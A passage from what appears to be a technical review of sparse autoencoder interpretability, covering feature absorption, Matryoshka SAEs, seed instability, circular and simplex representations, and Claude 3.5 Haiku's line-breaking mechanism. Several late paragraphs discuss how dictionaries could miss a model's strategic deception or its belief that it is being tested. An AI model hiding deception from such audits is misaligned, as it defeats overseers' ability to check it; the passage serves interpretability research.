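The dictionary a researcher would hope for has one latent for s and another for v. "Sun" activates one latent and "snake" activates two. But there is another dictionary that reconstructs both words perfectly:

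- The "snake" latent's direction becomes s + v, so it supplies the first letter as well as the word.
- The encoder of the "starts with S" latent now computes the amount of s minus the amount of v. This gives 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "snake".

Now only one latent is active on "snake". On 100 words that start with S, five of them "snake", the first dictionary has 95 + (5 × 2) = 105 activations and the second has 100, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. If each of the 100 words had its own latent, the totals would be 200 and 100, and absorption would have become complete splitting because the "starts with S" latent in the second dictionary would never be active.

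In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove that training can get there by small steps, each of which lowers the penalty. Let δ be the share of s that the "snake" latent has taken over. With directions of length one, the total activity on "snake" is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 when δ is 0 to 1.41 when δ is 1, while the reconstruction stays exact throughout. In a TopK SAE, the gain is that absorption frees one of the k places for something else in the activation.

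Absorption preserves the first-letter information in the "snake" latent, and a probe on all the latents could find it. But an analyst who has checked dozens of examples of the "starts with S" latent may wrongly take its inactivity to mean that the letter is absent.

### First letters in real models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and found the latent that best matched each probe.

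One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

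The team then tested which latent the model's answer depended on. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than doing the same to any other latent. After they removed the part of this latent's direction that lay along the probe's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that was stored in the "short" latent.

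Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on two more models. It was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. No SAE matched the probes. With few active latents, the first-letter latents missed many words but gave few false alarms, and allowing more active latents mostly replaced the missed words with false alarms. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the team counted only cases in which the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent clearly took their place.

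Absorption can also be partial. In a small synthetic experiment, the narrow feature occurred with the general one 95 per cent of the time and alone otherwise. When both were present, the general latent stayed active, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Partial absorption can therefore occur even when the narrow feature sometimes appears without the general one, and an activation threshold set on ordinary cases could miss the cases where the latent is weaker.

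Training on more data does not reduce absorption either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption. Larger dictionaries make absorption worse, and better optimisation does not help because absorption lowers the loss. Absorption is therefore a structural result of the standard training objective, but a different objective might produce better latents in a dictionary of the same form.

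### Matryoshka SAEs and other repairs

The Matryoshka SAE makes such a change. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and trained five nested groups of them, each to reconstruct the activation as well as it could on its own. The groups were the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The training loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

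Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "snake" is not. The smallest dictionary then has no "snake" latent, so its reconstruction of the word is worse if "starts with S" is inactive. All five reconstructions use the same activity value for each latent, so "starts with S" stays active when the "snake" latent is also active. The "snake" latent then only has to add v.

On Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It used an average of one latent for each first letter, compared with three. It was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and its results mostly stayed stable or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. But it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer.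 Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and is not a fundamental limit. Their results support this for common concepts with common special cases.

It is less clear whether the repair works for rare concepts. The ordering protects a general latent only from narrower latents in later groups. The first group has to reconstruct everything as well as it can with 2,048 latents, so it fills up with common features, and every letter of the alphabet is common. A rare general concept would probably end up in the last group with its special cases, where the incentive to absorb still applies. Nobody has tested this directly, but in the synthetic experiment with realistic frequencies, the Matryoshka SAE found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. It recovered slightly more features of middling frequency than the other designs, but missed some of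 the most common ones.

Other designs change the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used matching pursuit, a greedy search that adds one latent at a time. As Plascencia recounts, this captured hierarchies in synthetic data that ordinary SAEs missed. The encoder takes one step for each active latent, so it loses much of the speed that made SAEs attractive. More recent designs build a tree of general and specific latents into the dictionary. This complicates interpretation, because a latent can be active whenever another one is without representing a more general concept.

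### Larger dictionaries and basic units

Splitting would matter less if it stopped once a dictionary had reached the model's smallest meaningful parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, find a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

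To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added new information. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already held that information, and the combined dictionary now included it twice. As a shortcut, they classed a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this standard, one dictionary missed 657 of the 1,536 latents in a dictionary twice its size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

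Many of the other latents were combinations. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. An SAE could describe any coloured shape using six latents, with two active at a time, or using nine latents such as "blue square", with only one active. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

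The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns leave out almost half of it. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary, so it too tends to merge things that occur together, and its parts need not be the model's basic units either. Leask and colleagues doubt that training larger SAEs is enough to find basic units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. They did not test dictionaries with millions of latents, but their result agrees with the theory Dorrell sets out, in which a wide enough dictionary keeps dividing its latents until each one covers a single ray of data.

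A larger dictionary misses fewer concepts, so incompleteness is not inherent to the method, but it is also more likely to learn composite latents. No single size is best for every purpose.

### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines the random values that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a single latent in the other, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

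Dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more latents active at once. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries found more than 90 per cent agreement.

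The latents without a partner had lower label scores on average, but some scored very well, which suggests they were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had a label score of 0.87, yet the latent assigned to it in the other run was unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10.

Runs may differ because the model has more features than the dictionary can hold and each run finds a different selection, but this cannot fully explain the differences if all features are equally easy to find. In the Pythia experiment, 58 per cent of latents had no partner in a given second run. If each run drew at random from the same pool, about 1 per cent (0.58⁸) would have no partner in any of eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one.

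Training runs may find different latents because there is a long tail of features that training seldom finds, or because many latents are arbitrary ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. There is some support for each explanation. The least frequently active latents tended to be the ones that no other run shared, which fits a long tail of rare features. But Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that did recur between runs. In that case, the runs find the same region but divide it differently, so the information is scattered rather than lost.

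More training data can remove part of the disagreement between runs. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of latents closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent did after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million. It is unknown how much disagreement would remain with unlimited data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that separate runs will reuse the same features.

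Failing to find a concept in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Training and searching several dictionaries would find more concepts, but would take several times as much compute.

### Rare but important concepts

The only measure of a latent's importance in dictionary training is how much it lowers the loss. A latent for a feature of strength a that occurs in a fraction p of activations can lower the average squared error by at most about p × a². In the synthetic test, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so one of the rarest would have to be about 140 times as strong for its latent to be able to lower the error by as much.

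Extra latents may split features the dictionary already represents instead of capturing rare ones, because splitting can lower the loss more. Suppose the sparsity weight λ is 0.1, and two perpendicular features of strength 1 occur together once in a thousand activations. Each time they do, the total latent activity is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a single latent for the pair. Adding that redundant latent lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.59 / 1,000, or about 0.00006. A latent for an unrepresented feature of the same strength that occurs once in 100,000 activations lowers it by at most 0.00001, about a sixth as much.

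How often a concept appears depends on the text, so this is still not a structural limit. The SAEs described here learned mostly from web pages and other general text, and a concept that is rare there might be common when a model is working as an agent or answering questions about its own conduct. Researchers can add more text of that kind. The choice of activations also matters. Ghosh and colleagues found that samples chosen to be as varied as possible gave latents with better label scores than random samples did in 79 per cent of comparisons, though with worse reconstruction. They did not measure whether rare concepts were easier to find.

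Adding text works only if someone can produce the relevant cases. If a model deceives strategically only under conditions nobody has thought to create, the training data will contain no examples of that deception. Even when examples exist, they may not be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every available example of a model hiding its aims comes from a model under test, a dictionary may learn one latent for both, and separating them would require examples of one without the other.

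A specific latent can absorb part of a general one only if the specific case is common enough to have its own latent. A general "deception" latent would therefore be most likely to miss deception in familiar settings, such as fiction or card games, and might stay active in settings too unusual to have their own latents. That would help an auditor, provided the dictionary had learned the general concept. As the dictionary grew, though, more of the unusual settings would get their own latents, and the general latent would fail to activate in some of those too.

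## Curved and multi-dimensional representations in language models

In the synthetic tests of recovery, every feature had its own fixed direction. But researchers have found variables in real networks that are not represented this way, such as days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. These findings opened a dispute over the linear representation hypothesis, partly because people mean different things by it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022. They argue that a claim about linear representations is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

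Under the strong form of the hypothesis, each feature needs only one dimension, each has its own direction or subspace, and an activation is the sum of its features. Any one of these three claims could be false while the others are true.

### Circles for days and months

Two numbers that a model stores together, such as latitude and longitude, could be two one-dimensional features that vary separately rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other, so a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible values for its vertical position.

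The team used SAEs to look for such features. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had a high cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 Small, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a measure of irreducibility. Days and months also formed ordered circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The team found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether models have few of them or the method missed them.

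To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 did no better than chance, so its circles may play no part in this kind of arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the team fitted a plane in which the days or months lay on a circle. They then moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and set everything outside the plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. A plane derived from the SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored an average of 2.01 higher than the old one with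 the SAE plane, compared with 2.58 higher with the directly fitted plane.

The circle can also represent values between the days. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. For the two transformers shown to use these circles, the results refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They are consistent with the other two claims, because each circle lies in a plane and other features can be added to it.

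### Onion codes in recurrent networks

A more radical counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state vector at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30.

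The smallest networks stored the position of each token as a magnitude. Suppose that a, b and c are the directions for three tokens and that each position has a tenth of the strength of the one before. The sequence b, c, a then becomes

h = 1·b + 0.1·c + 0.01·a

The network outputs b because it is the most prominent token, then receives b as its next input and subtracts it from the state. That leaves c as the most prominent, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. In the trained networks, the scaling can also differ between entries of the vector. This representation saves space. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, and the second-smallest network has only 64 numbers in its state.

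Every position uses the same directions, so no subspace holds just the token in position two, for example. When the team tried to change individual tokens in the stored sequence by replacing the contents of a linear subspace, it worked at most 1 per cent of the time, with either 48 or 64 numbers in the state. Adding the difference between the new and old tokens' directions, scaled for the position, worked 83 per cent of the time with 48 numbers and 87 per cent with 64.

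Networks with 512 or 1,024 numbers did keep a separate subspace for each position, and replacing its contents worked 91 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively. The scaled intervention also worked on these networks, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. The case for an onion code in the small networks also depends on the fact that linear interventions failed on them and that ordinary probes, including nonlinear ones, could not read the whole sequence at once.

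The onion code is therefore a counterexample to the claim that each feature has its own direction or subspace, and the interventions show that the small networks use this code. The state is still a sum, but its directions do not identify its features. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar because they have to fit many features into the residual stream, but they did not test this. They also note that the code is suitable only for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse.

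### Belief states as a triangle

A third kind of geometry represents uncertainty. Suppose a process moves at random between three hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can best predict the next one by tracking the probability of each state. After each token, they multiply these probabilities by the chance of every transition that would emit it, then rescale them to sum to one. Because the three probabilities sum to one, they correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. A triangle and its counterparts in other dimensions are called simplexes.

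In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process of this kind, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Using linear regression on the final layer's 64-dimensional activations, they found a plane in which the activations formed the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the pattern disappeared.

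They also tested a process with 36 possible beliefs, some of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The model's activations still distinguished these beliefs. Distances between activations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). However, this geometry was spread over several layers and appeared clearly only when the team joined the activations of all layers.

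Like the circle, the triangle is evidence against one-dimensional features but fits the rest of the hypothesis. A belief is the sum p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃, where the v's are the corners and the p's are the probabilities, so three latents could represent it exactly. But they would not be independent features, because raising one probability lowers the others. The evidence for the triangle is weaker than for the circles, since regression shows that the geometry is present but not that the model uses it.

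*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for similar structures in an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B. It grouped SAE latents that write to similar subspaces and kept 13 groups whose combined output looked like a triangle or a tetrahedron. Latents that each cover a different region can form a triangle without representing a mixture of beliefs, so the paper tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Position was the better predictor for five of the 13 groups on at least one of two sets of examples, and for none of three random groups.

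Only one of the five groups also did well when Levinson steered the model towards a corner. That group's corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third grammatical person. The group scored 0.42 on steering, but one of the random groups scored 0.36, and Levinson calls his findings preliminary.

### What the defenders concede

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis reply that circles and triangles are linear in the sense that matters. As Csordás and colleagues recount, Chris Olah, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, argued after the work on circles that representing features as directions matters more than limiting each to one dimension. He also wrote that if representations are not linear in this sense, "it's back to the drawing board". Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the reply more precise by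 treating the hypothesis as a family of claims, where a feature may be a line, a plane or a larger subspace depending on the claim. Any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps lines as lines and planes as planes, so a circle in a plane is compatible with linearity.

Engels and colleagues agree, and propose a revised hypothesis in which an activation is a sparse sum of low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others. The disagreement over circles is therefore mostly about terminology. The onion code is a real exception, but it has so far been found only in small recurrent networks.

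The reply is a weaker defense of sparse dictionaries, because each latent is still a single direction with a single number. If features can be planes, the revised hypothesis may be true of a model even though the assumption behind its SAE, that each feature is a single direction, is false.

### Two ways to describe a circle

An SAE can still reconstruct a circle perfectly. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the dictionary has four latents pointing right, up, left and down. The point at 30 degrees is (0.87, 0.5), so the "right" latent is active at 0.87, the "up" latent at 0.5, and the other two are inactive. Every other point on the circle can also be reconstructed exactly with at most two active latents.

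Alternatively, the dictionary can place many latents around the circle and use only the nearest one. If the point is at an angle θ from that latent, the best reconstruction misses sin²θ of the squared length. With N evenly spaced latents, θ is at most π/N, and the average error is

1/2 − sin(2π/N) / (4π/N)

This is about 5 per cent for 8 latents and 0.3 per cent for 32. Each doubling of the number of latents cuts it to roughly a quarter. Tiling means covering a curve or surface with latents that each respond to a small part of it.

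Whether tiling pays depends on the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring shrinkage, the average loss is:

| Latents | Active at once | Squared length missed | Total activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 1.27 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.97 | 0.147 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.3% | 0.99 | 0.112 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 0.103 |

Eight tiles are worse than the four-latent solution, but 16 are better and 32 are better still. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize total activity, but tiling still frees one of its k active latents to represent something else. With or without that penalty, an SAE can keep reducing its loss as its dictionary grows by dividing the circle more finely. This differs from ordinary feature splitting because the circle has no natural parts where the splitting would stop.

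### Tiling at the expense of rare features

The more latents a dictionary uses to represent a common circle, the fewer it has for everything else. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when this becomes a serious problem. (A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape along which a model represents something.) They treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature, and assume that each latent serves only one feature and that features lie in perpendicular subspaces.

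Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that rare features are very rare, and a small β means that extra tiles keep helping for a long time. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is less than α, it grows only as

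N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues then trained small ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on artificial shapes to see whether β could be that small. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis, as in the four-latent solution for a circle.

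A likely reason is that these encoders use fixed thresholds. A latent that responds to a quarter of a circle of radius 1 has a threshold of about 0.71. The same latent responds to well over a third of a circle of radius 2, and never responds on a circle of radius 0.5. So one set of thresholds cannot produce neat tiles at every radius. This would not apply to a TopK encoder, which picks the largest scores whatever the radius.

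In real models, the distance from the centre varies. Engels and colleagues found that the main variation within their groups was in the feature's strength, so the day and month circles are really cones. Michaud and colleagues regard the early plateau as the best argument that tiling is harmless in practice.

Excessive tiling should produce many latents with almost identical directions, so they also looked for such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead, so the pairs were not dividing a curve between them. They leave open whether SAEs tile excessively in practice, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds in real models.

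### Five SAE designs on known manifolds

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured how SAEs divide up manifolds. In the simplest case, capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the same latents are active at every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and rarely overlaps with the others. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

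Capture provably occurs with an ideal encoder if the right group of latents exists, the reconstruction error is small and the largest overlap μ between latents is below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of the manifold's subspace. The bound on μ is the same strict condition that guarantees a unique sparse code. The four-latent description of a circle fails this condition because its "left" and "right" latents point in opposite directions.

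The team first tested TopK SAEs on synthetic data built from 48 manifolds, with six versions each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each manifold was placed in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of points on four of the manifolds. The dictionaries had 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 active at a time. Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer active, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, the dictionaries showed dilution.

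They then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using labelled data for nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age, day, year and political bias. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, days formed a circle and years formed a helix. Moving activations along several of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The smooth changes are good evidence that the later layers use the shapes.

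The team tested SAEs of five designs (ReLU with a penalty on total activity, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained kept rising until the number of latents was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace, then levelled off, so the SAEs were in dilution. Some extra latents are unavoidable because their activities cannot be negative. Two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, so a perfect description of a circle around zero needs at least three.

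The reconstructions still had the right shapes, built from short straight pieces. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that activated on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. An analyst who saw only the label of one of these latents would have little reason to suspect that the years formed a helix.

SAE latents can tile one curve in many equally good ways, which may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs that Paulo and Belrose measured. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the individual latents matched poorly, but the patterns of latent activity on points from a single manifold agreed strongly. The SAEs had therefore captured the same shape and divided it differently.

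### Finding the groups again

An analyst who doesn't already know that a manifold exists has to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by how similar their directions are, but this can fail because latents covering opposite sides of a shape may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents are active together.

They fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to a record of which latents were active on each token. For every pair of latents, it estimates how much the activity of one raises or lowers the chance that the other is active, given the activity of all the rest. The estimate is positive for latents that jointly span a subspace, which tend to be active together, and negative for latents that cover separate parts of a manifold, which tend not to be. A large value of either sign suggests that the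 two latents belong to the same manifold.

The Ising method clearly separated nine latents known to represent colours, days and temperatures into their three groups of three. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, also separated the groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not. When applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

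These examples are encouraging, but nine latents are a small test. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as possible but unreliable, because many latents respond to parts of several manifolds, making the groups harder to separate. They consider it a workaround until someone develops dictionaries whose basic units are shapes instead of directions.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed a manifold through the whole computation that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to determine where to end a line in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 and ends with "also called". The model continues the line if the next word is "tin", which fits, but starts a new one if the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters. The model receives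 only tokens, so it has to compute all these lengths itself.

The model's starting vector for each token includes information about the token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer estimate the distance, in characters, from the last line break to the current token. Each head attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The head converts this attention pattern into a rough character count, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs is a curve. Heads in the next layer sharpen the estimate.

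The team used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once, with 10 million latents, ten of which tracked the character count. Each of the ten was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widened as the count rose. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. Two or three neighbouring latents were active at each point, and the ten together reproduced the curve closely, apart from slight kinks.

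A curve that bends through several dimensions can represent all 150 counts with vectors of similar length and still keep the counts distinguishable. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart, or the largest counts would need very long vectors.

At the line-break token, the model represents the width of the previous line on a second curve. The query and key weights of certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each character count on the current line aligns with a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One head cannot determine the remaining space because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together resolve the ambiguity.

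Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, a latent for the planned word "aluminum" and a latent for the approaching line limit both activate a third latent, which raises the probability of a line break.

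Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer hurt the model's predictions mainly when the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in that subspace with a different one changed whether the model ended the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, caused some of the counting heads to attend to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model became much less likely to end the line in the right place. Most other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

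### One mechanism, two descriptions

The latents and the curves describe the same mechanism, and the team needed both to understand it. They made little progress at first using only probes, because they did not know that the model tracks the count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They found these variables through the latents.

But the labels were not enough, because dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks and their top texts did not show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues measured them on text with controlled line lengths. Even then, describing the computation with latents took many small interactions, while the geometric description needs only a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra effort a "complexity tax". Geometry reduced it here because they knew how to measure a character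 count. The curve would be much harder to find for a variable that nobody knows how to measure.

The study also found that, at least for this curve, larger dictionaries did not keep adding ever narrower tiles. Dictionaries of different sizes learned count latents with very similar ranges, although some of these latents split by line width.

Other researchers cannot repeat the full study without access to Claude's internals. To help them look for the mechanism in open models, Gurnee and colleagues published graphs of transcoder latents for a line-breaking prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. These graphs are a starting point for a replication, but a graph for one prompt does not show whether those models use the same curves and rotations.

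### Which representations are scattered and which are lost

Sparse dictionary learning splits the circles, the helix of years and the curve of character counts across separate latents. The reconstructions preserve their shapes, and researchers have rebuilt them from groups of latents. But while a single latent may correctly indicate that the day is Wednesday, it does not show that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday on a circle that the model uses for arithmetic. A larger dictionary would not fix this, because each latent would still be one direction. Dictionaries built from small subspaces might avoid the problem, and so might better ways of grouping latents.

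An SAE would probably also split a belief state that fits within one layer across several latents. This could matter for detecting deception if a model represents how likely it is that someone is testing it. Nobody has shown that models represent this particular belief as a simplex. If one did, latents near the corners might have clear labels, such as "this is a test", while an intermediate belief would appear as weak activity in several latents. An analyst who checked only whether the "test" latent was strongly active would miss the intermediate belief. When a belief is spread over several layers, as in Shai and colleagues' second process, an SAE trained on one layer receives only part of it.

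In Michaud and colleagues' model, an SAE can lose information about the rare features that get no latents, rather than about the manifold itself. This loss has not been shown to happen in real SAEs.

Sparse dictionaries would be most likely to lose information directly when applied to onion codes. In the example with three tokens, the last contributes only about one ten-thousandth of the state's squared length, so training would gain almost nothing by reconstructing it. The stronger tokens might get latents, but an analyst who read only the labels would learn which tokens were stored and miss their order, which the magnitudes encode. These are predictions from the form of the code, since Csordás and colleagues tested probes and interventions, not sparse dictionaries.

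## What dictionaries lose: reconstruction error and comparisons with probes

Information that a dictionary loses ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Studying that error covers everything the dictionary drops, but gives little idea of what the dropped information means. To test whether a specific property is lost, researchers can compare probes on the activations with probes on the latents or the reconstruction, but they need labelled examples.

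The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to what is missing. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures distance in activation space, not directly whether a property can still be read from the reconstruction. Running the model on reconstructions at least shows how much the error affects its predictions. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, describe such a test, which Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-4. When reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents replaced one layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

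### Predicting the error from the activation

Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but seems to level off above zero. They suggested that activations might contain something denser than sparse features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) followed this up by looking for patterns in the error.

They used 329 publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE, they fitted one linear regression to predict the error vector from the activation and another to predict the error's squared length, then tested both on held-out activations. The regressions typically explained about half of the variance in the error vector (15 to 72 per cent, depending on the SAE) and over 90 per cent of the variance in its squared length (70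 to 95 per cent).

Shrinkage alone does not explain this result. An error that only made every reconstruction too short would be easy to predict, but it would point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it. Simpler predictors of the error's size, such as the number of active latents or the model's own prediction loss, did much worse than the full activation.

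Larger SAEs also had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary gives only limited help with the tokens that a small one reconstructs worst.

### Linear and nonlinear error

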